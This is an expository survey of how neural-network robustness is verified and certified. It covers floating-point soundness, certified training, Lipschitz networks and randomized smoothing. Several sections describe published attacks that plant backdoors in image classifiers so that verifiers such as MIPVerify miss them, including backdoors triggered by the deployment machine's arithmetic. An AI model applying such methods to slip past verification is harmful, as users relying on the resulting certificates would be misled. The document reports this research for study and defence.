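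A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, but the mathematical description of a network does not specify the order of addition. The software library and the hardware determine that order. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways. A GPU splits a sum among many parallel units, so the grouping can change between runs. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations that tolerates the resulting differences in output, lists scheduling and the merging of operations among the causes.

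Rounding can also break a property that seems obvious from a function's formula. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that takes more computation. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

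A verifier has to deal with rounding in two places, its own calculation and the network's. Three experiments have exploited one or the other.

### A backdoor that the solver missed

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, attacked the calculation in MIPVerify, the integer-programming tool of Tjeng and colleagues, which in theory decides every case exactly. They took the digit classifier for which MIPVerify had reported an error of 4.38% at an L∞ distance of 0.1, and added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen pattern in the image triggers. Brightening the top left pixel to more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 shifted the network's answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every test image, so every image had an adversarial example well within that distance of 0.1 and the true error was 100%, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38%.

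The network and the solver both used 64-bit numbers but performed their additions in different orders, and the extra neurons made the network's behaviour depend on that order. Smaller networks built on the same principle caused MIPVerify to give wrong results with each of three solvers, the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source GLPK, in every configuration the researchers tried. A user can't easily correct this, because the commercial solvers' rules for ordering additions are unpublished.

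Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight at random by a tiny fraction before verification defends against their own attack. A change of one part in a billion left the clean classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and its verified error at 4.38%. The backdoor relied on large numbers cancelling exactly, which the noise prevented. The backdoor should stop working for good in about half of the altered copies. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify now detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence, and warn that giving the solver more precision than the network would allow a similar attack that exploits the new difference in precision.

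### Honest weights and chosen images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained two classifiers, one for digits and one for small colour photographs. Without altering the weights, they looked for images that MIPVerify wrongly declared safe. The solver calculated in 64-bit precision, while the networks ran in 32-bit on five implementations of the same layers included in PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

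The worst margin in the ball around an image changes continuously as the image changes, so some images between the robust and non-robust ones have a worst margin above zero by less than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard used this fact to find failures. They darkened test images until the verifier only just accepted them, then searched the ball for a nearby image that the real program misclassified. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (16 of 160 for digits and 66 of 160 for photographs). Each implementation failed on some images. The fastest GPU method, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82.

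A complete verifier is especially vulnerable because it accepts images right up to the boundary. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the 32 darkened ones, because its loose bounds acted as an accidental safety margin. Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN only with a network whose structure and weights they designed for the purpose.

Jia and Rinard argue that adding a margin, such as verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, does not provide a guarantee, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin, and an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the error. They are right about such an attacker. For a network from a trusted source, a margin seems a reasonable precaution, though its size would be a guess.

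### Theoretical and practical soundness

The third experiment, *No Soundness in the Real World*, concerns the machine on which the network will run. It starts by distinguishing two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself rounds its calculations. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce, in whatever precision and order of operations that program uses.

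Interval arithmetic shows that a theoretically sound verifier can still be wrong about the deployed program. To be theoretically sound, an interval program rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Szász (2025), presenting joint work with Bánhelyi and Jelasity, applies this to the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1, whose exact value is 2^53 + 2. If the verifier adds the two ones first, no rounding occurs and its interval contains only 2^53 + 2. A deployed program that adds 2^53 and 1 first loses both ones to rounding and returns 2^53, which lies outside the interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 and contained both results.

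A proof can also fail because the verifier and the program it checks use different precision. A 64-bit interval program proves that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is exactly 1, but a 32-bit floating-point program working from left to right returns 0.

Intervals are practically sound in one case, when the verifier performs the same operations as the program, in the same order and precision. Its interval then contains the program's result, because a number rounded to the nearest value always lies between the same number rounded down and rounded up. This case is of limited use because plain intervals are too loose for most networks, and the sharper methods merge several layers into one linear function, so they never carry out the program's own operations. The proof would also hold for only one order of operations. Zombori and colleagues point out that where the hardware may use any of several orders, the verifier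 has to cover all of them, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the sum.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity exploited this gap in an attack. They planted backdoors that activate depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, without any special pattern in the image. Such a network can behave as verified on one machine and swap its classes on another. Szász concludes that no existing neural-network verifier is floating-point sound, and that a verifier has to examine the network together with its deployment environment.

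Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, sorts the tools less severely:

| What the tool accounts for | Tools |
|---|---|
| Neither its own rounding nor the network's | α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV |
| Its own rounding | PyRAT |
| The network's rounding | ERAN, FMIPVerify, QNNVerifier |

In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers describe it as floating-point sound, and by the first definition it may well be. The disagreement about the last row probably arises because Murray judges a tool against the standard rules of floating-point arithmetic, while Szász judges it against whatever the deployed system does. Murray accepts that hardware which departs from the assumed rules undermines any verifier.

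### What happens when nobody has tampered with the network

The backdoor attacks of 2021 and 2025 require an attacker who can alter the weights, and the 2025 attack also requires some knowledge of the system on which the network will run. The attacker could be a supplier who submits a network to an authority for approval, or someone who publishes a model that a company downloads and verifies before use. Jia and Rinard did not need to tamper with the weights, but they had to construct images extremely close to the verifier's limit. These results don't show how often ordinary images with ordinary weights receive a false certificate.

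Murray tested this on a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray had published in 2025. The certifier calculates a bound on how fast a network's scores can change and compares it with the margin at the image. It uses exact fractions, and a machine-checked proof covers the program itself, so Murray could exploit only the rounding that occurs when the network runs. Allowed to choose any 32-bit input, Murray found false certificates for all three classifiers tested, but only at L2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. The certifier's normal radii for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3.

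Murray then searched around unaltered test images at the normal radii, allowing only pixel values that an ordinary image file can hold, and found no false certificates for the three honestly trained classifiers. The search could have missed some, but the result is plausible because the rounding errors were very small and most images passed the certifier's check comfortably.

Murray altered the parameters of the same classifiers so that the gap between exact and rounded scores grew about a millionfold. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for a classifier of clothing images and 370 (7.9%) for one of small colour photographs. The certifier could not distinguish the original networks from the altered ones because they are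 almost the same in exact arithmetic.

For a network that wasn't built to fool the verifier, then, a certificate from a real-number verifier is probably reliable in practice if the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic, although the proof doesn't establish this. Rounding errors matter more at lower precision. When the same classifiers ran in 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009, which is no longer negligible compared with 0.141. Manino and colleagues note that some hardware accelerators use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

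### Adding the rounding to the proof

One way to address this is to include the rounding errors in the bounds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for integer programming in *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*. They report that their tool, FMIPVerify, verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. However, this approach limits the size of the problems the tool can handle. According to Murray, they evaluated it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth as large as Murray's own.

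Murray's method keeps the fast certifier and adds one term to its check, so the margin must also exceed a bound on how much rounding can change the scores, both at the image and anywhere in the ball around it. An optional step runs the network once in 64-bit precision and uses the measured values to tighten that bound. The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments, and it certified nothing for the altered networks at the normal radii.

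The table gives certified accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes ERAN, an established verifier that also accounts for the network's rounding. EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

| Images | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurement | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
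| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The comparison favoured ERAN because Murray gave it a smaller ball to certify and counted only part of its rounding error. ERAN still lost most of its certificates on three of the five classifiers, because it adds a rounding allowance to each product and these allowances compound from layer to layer. Murray's certifier was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. But the networks had been trained to suit this type of certificate, so these results are weak evidence about other networks.

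Before measurement, the rounding term removed more than half of the certified accuracy on colour photographs. Murray attributes the loss to the photographs, whose pixel vectors are long compared with the radius being certified. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers, while the margin that the certifier needs grows with the radius. The network's size was not the cause, since the 62-class letter classifier has the same hidden layers and lost less than one percentage point.

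The method has been shown only on fully connected ReLU networks, and in 16-bit arithmetic it certifies nothing. It also depends on the program following the standard rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, breaks these rules by replacing extremely small numbers with zero in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. An extension of the bounds covers this case.

A more direct approach is to verify the network's source code with tools made for ordinary software, which already model floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on a benchmark of 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and none in the rest, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one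 layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for the mathematical functions made no visible difference. Most of them had improved sharply after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, which suggests that their developers had paid little attention to such code before.

### Networks without rounding differences

Another approach is to use a fixed-point network, which stores its values as whole multiples of a small step, so that adding them amounts to adding integers. As long as no sum exceeds the largest number the format can hold, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, and a verifier can model the computation exactly. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach and point to networks with only two possible values per weight, for which sound and complete verification already exists.

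The designer has to choose a step fine enough for accuracy and rule out overflow, and the resulting network is a different function from the one that training produced. Proofs for these networks also have to treat rounding to the nearest step as part of the function, which adds places where the verifier may have to split into cases. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, combined gradient-based search with bound propagation and verified image networks in PyTorch's integer format faster than earlier methods.

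An operator can also keep floating-point numbers and force every machine to add in the same order. This removes the variation between runs but not the rounding, which the verifier still has to model. *TAO* describes the loss of performance and the engineering effort as non-trivial.

### Verified certifiers and checkable proofs

Programming errors can make a verifier wrong even if its theory is right and rounding plays no part. A verifier that reports a violation can supply the violating input, which anyone can check by running the network on it, but a "safe" verdict comes with no comparable evidence. *DelBugV* (2023), a tool for tracking down such errors, uses this check to determine which of two verifiers is faulty when they disagree.

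The yearly competition works the same way. Kaulen and colleagues accept a claimed violation only if the input produces it in onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. Only such an input can overturn a "safe" verdict, so a wrong one goes unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) addresses this with a benchmark of networks that contain hidden counterexamples, for which "safe" is known to be wrong. The benchmark can expose an unsound tool, but a tool that passes may still be unsound.

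A proof about the verifier's own code would settle that, and Tobler, Syeda and Murray's certifier has one. But that certifier is slow because it computes with exact fractions, and it took tens of hours to prepare the colour-photograph classifier. Murray's newer certifier completes the same step in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit arithmetic with a proven bound on its error. The mathematics behind the newer certifier is machine-checked, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

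A proof of the large verifiers' whole code won't be practical soon, because they change too often and rely on too much outside software. They could instead write out a proof of each "safe" verdict for a small separate program to check. For the earlier example, f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(2x), the written proof would record the split at x = 0 and a contradiction for each side. On the right, f(x) = 0.25 + x. A violation needs f(x) ≤ 0, and together with x ≥ 0 this gives 0.25 ≤ 0, which is false. On the left, f(x) = 0.25, which contradicts f(x) ≤ 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement like 0.25 ≤ 0. The verifier has to find the weights, but the checker only multiplies and adds, which it can do in exact fractions.

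Such a proof needs an entry for every branch of the search, about 2.1 million for the sum of 40 copies of f, but nobody has to trust the solver. A proof checker would have rejected MIPVerify's verdicts on the backdoored digit classifier, because no valid weights exist for a false statement. It would not have stopped a backdoor that depends on the deployment environment, because the inequalities still describe a network in exact arithmetic. For a fixed-point network, the inequalities can describe the program's own integer operations, so a checked proof would also apply to the program.

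## Classifiers designed to come with a guarantee

A network that resists attacks can still be almost impossible to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a classifier on attacked versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was still 72.41% when AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. But the verifier α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. They trained a second network of the same structure with a method that makes proofs easier. Its accuracy under attack was a little lower, at 68.39%, but the verifier certified 65.08% of the images.

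Researchers have three main ways to build a classifier that is easy to certify. They can train a network until simple bounds on its output become tight. They can restrict its layers to limit how much its scores change when the image changes slightly. Or they can run the classifier on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and use the most common prediction.

### Training on bounds

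Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right class a low score compared with the others. Ideally, training would lower the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation ball around each training image, but finding that loss exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an altered image that an attack has found, which may be lower than the worst loss. Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst loss, which it calculates from lower bounds on the margins, usually obtained by interval bound propagation (IBP).

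With two classes, the usual loss at a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose an attack lowers the margin to 0.5, the lowest margin in the ball is 0.3, and the interval bound guarantees only a margin of at least −1. The losses at these three margins are 0.47, 0.55 and 1.31. Reducing the third loss raises the interval bound, and once that bound is above zero, it alone proves the image robust.

The interval loss of 1.31 exceeds the true worst-case loss of 0.55 because it includes combinations of neuron values that cannot occur. Training on the interval loss alone therefore restricts the network more than necessary and makes it less accurate. Recent methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP adds α times the interval loss to (1 − α) times the attack loss. With α = 0.1, the mixture in the example is 0.56, close to the true 0.55. SABR applies intervals to a smaller box around the image that the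 attack found. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, mixes losses like MTL-IBP but trains the network's output on the attacked image to match the class probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher" network instead of the label. The losses used by these methods are not guaranteed upper bounds, but the certificates remain sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

Surprisingly, intervals work best here even though they are the loosest bounds. Training with tighter linear bounds has consistently given worse results. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. Tighter bounds can make the loss jump as the parameters change, which makes it harder to minimize. Interval training also steers the network towards parameters for which intervals are accurate, as they were for the shorter of the two equivalent networks in the earlier example.

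The table gives the results Melis and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, in percent. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images the classifier gets right.

| Method | Clean, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
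| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

Since plain IBP, certified accuracy has risen by nine percentage points at 2/255, but by only about half a point at 8/255 among the ReLU networks (all those in the table except SortNet). The order of the best methods at 8/255 is also uncertain. AD-CERT leads CC-DIST, which also learns from a teacher, by 0.32 points, but in another experiment by the same researchers, AD-CERT scored 0.24 points lower than in the table.

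A better verifier would help these networks very little. AD-CERT's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 36.69%, so even a perfect verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. The tradeoff is lower accuracy on unaltered images, of which AD-CERT classified 53.69% correctly, compared with 73.55% for its teacher.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, question how much of the reported progress is real. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most researchers publish one setting that compares well with earlier work. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead automatically searched 300 settings per method and compared the best trade-offs. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that combines intervals with linear bounds, gained nearly six points of clean accuracy over its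 best published result. They conclude that progress has stalled at 8/255, where each of the four methods they compared, including plain IBP, gave the best result for some balance of the two accuracies.

Kaulen and colleagues also object to the common practice of choosing settings by their score on the test images. CTBench, the source of the IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP figures in the table, follows this practice. When they instead chose settings on a separate fifth of the training images, every method did worse on the test images. Some of that loss may come from having fewer training images, but published figures are probably somewhat too high.

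Networks produced by certified training still take a long time to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours and did not change how the methods compared. The networks are also small, and the standard one has seven layers. The largest images in these comparisons come from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection. AD-CERT certifies 28.19% of these images at 1/255.

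### Networks whose scores change slowly

A score function F is L-Lipschitz if moving the image by some distance moves the scores by at most L times that distance:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

With L2 distance on both sides, this inequality turns the margin at x into a certificate. Let M be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the scores move by a distance t, the gap shrinks fastest when the top score falls by t/√2 and its rival rises by t/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2·t. Since t is at most L‖x′ − x‖, the label cannot change while ‖x′ − x‖ is below

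radius = M / (L√2).

With a margin of 0.4 and L = 1, the radius is 0.4/1.414 = 0.283, or about 72/255. The smallest change that closes the margin lowers the top score by 0.2 and raises its rival by 0.2. This moves the scores by √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283, and because L = 1, the image must move at least as far. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and no search.

The same argument works for L∞ distance. If each score can change by at most L times the size of the perturbation, the guaranteed radius is M/(2L). SortNet, the best method in the table at 8/255, is a network with L = 1 in this distance.

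A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary network, the margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network, which has L = 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. Chiron and colleagues point out that rescaling the scores does not change the certified radius, because dividing all scores by the same number divides both M and L by that number.

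### Keeping the constant tight

A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the network. For an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

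Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Its constant is 1, and so is that of any product of orthogonal matrices. ReLU, applied between the layers, also has a constant of 1, but it turns every negative number into zero and so removes differences that the network might need for a large margin. Designers therefore often replace it with operations that keep a vector's length, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values.

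An ordinary training step adds a correction to W, and the result is usually not orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. The first adds a penalty for departing from WᵀW = I, which keeps W only approximately orthogonal. The second trains an unconstrained matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, this W is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. The third changes the training algorithm so that each step moves W from one orthogonal matrix to another.

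These constructions once slowed training considerably, particularly for convolutions, the layers that apply one small filter across the whole image. *Orthogonium* (2025), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of about 10% compared with ordinary convolutions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

An orthogonal network can still have tiny margins, so its loss must reward large ones. A common method subtracts L√2·ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. For the loss to be low, that class must then outscore every other class by enough to certify a radius of ε. This uses up some of the network's capacity, because with L fixed, the scores can change only by a limited amount between two similar images of different classes, and the network cannot give both a large margin.

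If L is too small, every radius comes out too large. The power method, a popular way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L. In earlier work, Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. Brau and colleagues report that in one demonstration this code certified 98.42% of a digit test set at radius 1.58, although an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that distance.

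### Why standard attention has no such constant

Many current image models are transformers, which cut the picture into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and combine the tokens by "attention". An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so it can enlarge a change in the input by at most a fixed factor. Attention computes its weights from products of tokens, so this factor depends on the input.

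The smallest case has two tokens that are single numbers, s and t, with all trained parameters equal to 1. The first output of the attention layer is

(s·e^(s²) + t·e^(st)) / (e^(s²) + e^(st)).

At s = 0, the slope of this output with respect to s is (t² + 2)/4, which is 1.5 when t = 2 and 100.5 when t = 20. The slope grows without limit as t increases, so no single L can hold for all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite constant exists for actual images, but it may be far too large to give a useful radius.

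Researchers have replaced the dot products in attention with distances between tokens or rescaled similarities, which do have a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable with those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) presented Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. LipNeXt uses neither attention nor convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly also flipping the sign of its values. They therefore combine neighbouring positions by shifting a quarter of the channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and use orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered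 clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

The training algorithm moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices. An exact step needs a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute, so the algorithm uses only the first few terms of the exponential's series. These are nearly exact because the steps in large networks are so small. Small errors still accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training images. LipNeXt also trains in 16-bit arithmetic, which is fast, but Brau and colleagues warn that the constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole process, so the doubts about rounding apply here too.

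The table shows ImageNet results in percent, with radii in L2 distance. Each row is a separately trained network.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
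| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher than that of BRONet trained on the same photographs, but only 0.5 points higher than that of BRONet trained with additional generated images. Its clean accuracy improved more. At radius 1 the gain is 8.2 points, though the only comparison is with a network about a fortieth of its size. No single network achieved both the 57.0% and the 22.4%, because training for the larger radius reduced clean accuracy to 41.0%.

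Making the networks larger would probably help further, at least if they are made wider. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of the layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers made almost no difference (26.9% and 26.8%).

On CIFAR-10 the largest networks began to memorize the training set, and clean accuracy rose while certified accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues therefore added training images from a diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step. With these images, a network of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. BRONet, also trained with generated images, reached 87.2% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 78.3%, 67.4% and 54.5% at the same radii, so the larger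 network's improvement over BRONet is greatest in clean accuracy and small at the two larger radii. Certified accuracy rises only slowly with more data, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new, "smoothed" classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. Formally, g(x) is the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c), where δ is the noise.

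Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, restate the theorem of Cohen and colleagues from 2019 that gives the certificate. If the most likely class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then g gives the same answer within an L2 radius of

(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the simpler formula σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) never overstates the radius. If σ = 0.5 and the top class gets 99% of the vote, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

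The theorem works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap. For any f, moving the image by a distance d can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most d/σ. In the example, a change of 0.5 can reduce the vote from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 1 can reduce it to 63%. The vote can't fall to 50% until the change reaches 1.16. The bound means that Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Brau and colleagues use this to show that smoothing, which obtains the constant by averaging, rests on the same principle as Lipschitz networks, which obtain it from their layers.

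### The price of a vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a sample of n noisy copies and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. Researchers usually accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the bound is about 98.65%, and using it instead of 99% reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11.

The number of copies also limits the radius, even when every copy gets the same label. For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, so the last tenfold increase in work adds only 0.31. *RRISE* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 validation images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to the paper, whereas Lipschitz networks need one run per image.

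Hu and colleagues argue that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The second claim seems overstated for images on which the vote is clear. If all 10,000 copies agree, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 1.60 to 1.50. The number of samples is a more serious drawback because the guarantee applies to g, not f. Even a prediction without a certificate therefore requires a vote for every image, although with fewer copies. If the vote is too close, the program abstains.

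Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that smoothing works with almost any model and that the copies can run in parallel, whereas bound propagation requires special training and limits the choice of architecture.

Recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. *RRISE* is designed to reuse work across images so that each new image does not need many runs. These shortcuts preserve the guarantee only if the estimated vote is still a valid lower bound.

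### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so the vote is too close to certify much. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) instead put a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier. The diffusion model removes the noise in a single step, and the classifier receives a nearly clean image. The theorem still holds because the two models together can be treated as f.

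The cleaned picture is not quite the original. The diffusion model misjudges the noise slightly, and the classifier has never seen images with these errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that produces especially harmful errors and train the classifier on the results. This gives the best smoothing figures for ImageNet among the recent work considered here, in percent:

| L2 radius | Ready-made classifier | Trained on random denoising errors | Trained on harmful denoising errors |
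|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| 1 | 54 | 59 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 | 39 | 40 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 29 |

Clean accuracy in the last column was 79% for the two smaller radii and 68% for the two larger ones, which needed more noise. The test used only 100 images, so the 64% could be anywhere between about 54% and 73% from sampling error alone, and the differences between neighbouring columns are weak evidence. The advantage over LipNeXt, which certifies 22.4% at radius 1, is much larger than the sampling error.

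On CIFAR-10, the better method depends on the radius. Using smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% of 500 images at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1. Their classifier's clean accuracy is 75.2%, so it cannot match the 81.7% that LipNeXt certifies at radius 0.14. The two methods are about level near 0.28, where LipNeXt certifies 68.6%. At 0.42 LipNeXt certifies 55.8%, which is less than smoothing certifies at 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues used a relatively small classifier to make their comparison of methods fair, and a stronger one might do better.

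### How large these radii are

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 radius of 1 allows only a small change to each value if the change is spread evenly over the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so each would change by 1/√150,528 = 0.0026, or 0.66/255. Image files store values in whole steps of 1/255, so in practice the attacker could change 65,025 values (43%) by one step each. The same radius also allows a single value to change from 0 to 1.

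A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows one value to change by 36 steps, or 1,296 values to change by one step each. Those 1,296 values are 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image but less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image.

L∞ and L2 certificates are hard to compare because, at these radii, each covers changes that the other does not. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 0.14 at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7%. LipNeXt is therefore not necessarily better than AD-CERT, which certifies 35.84% at an L∞ radius of 8/255.

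On CIFAR-10, the corners of the L∞ ball of radius 2/255 are at L2 distance 0.43 from its center, so every L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers the ball. The smoothed classifier of Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore has a certified accuracy of at least 62.8% at an L∞ distance of 2/255. Its certificates are probabilistic, but this accuracy is close to AD-CERT's 65.08%, even though smoothing was not designed for L∞ distances.

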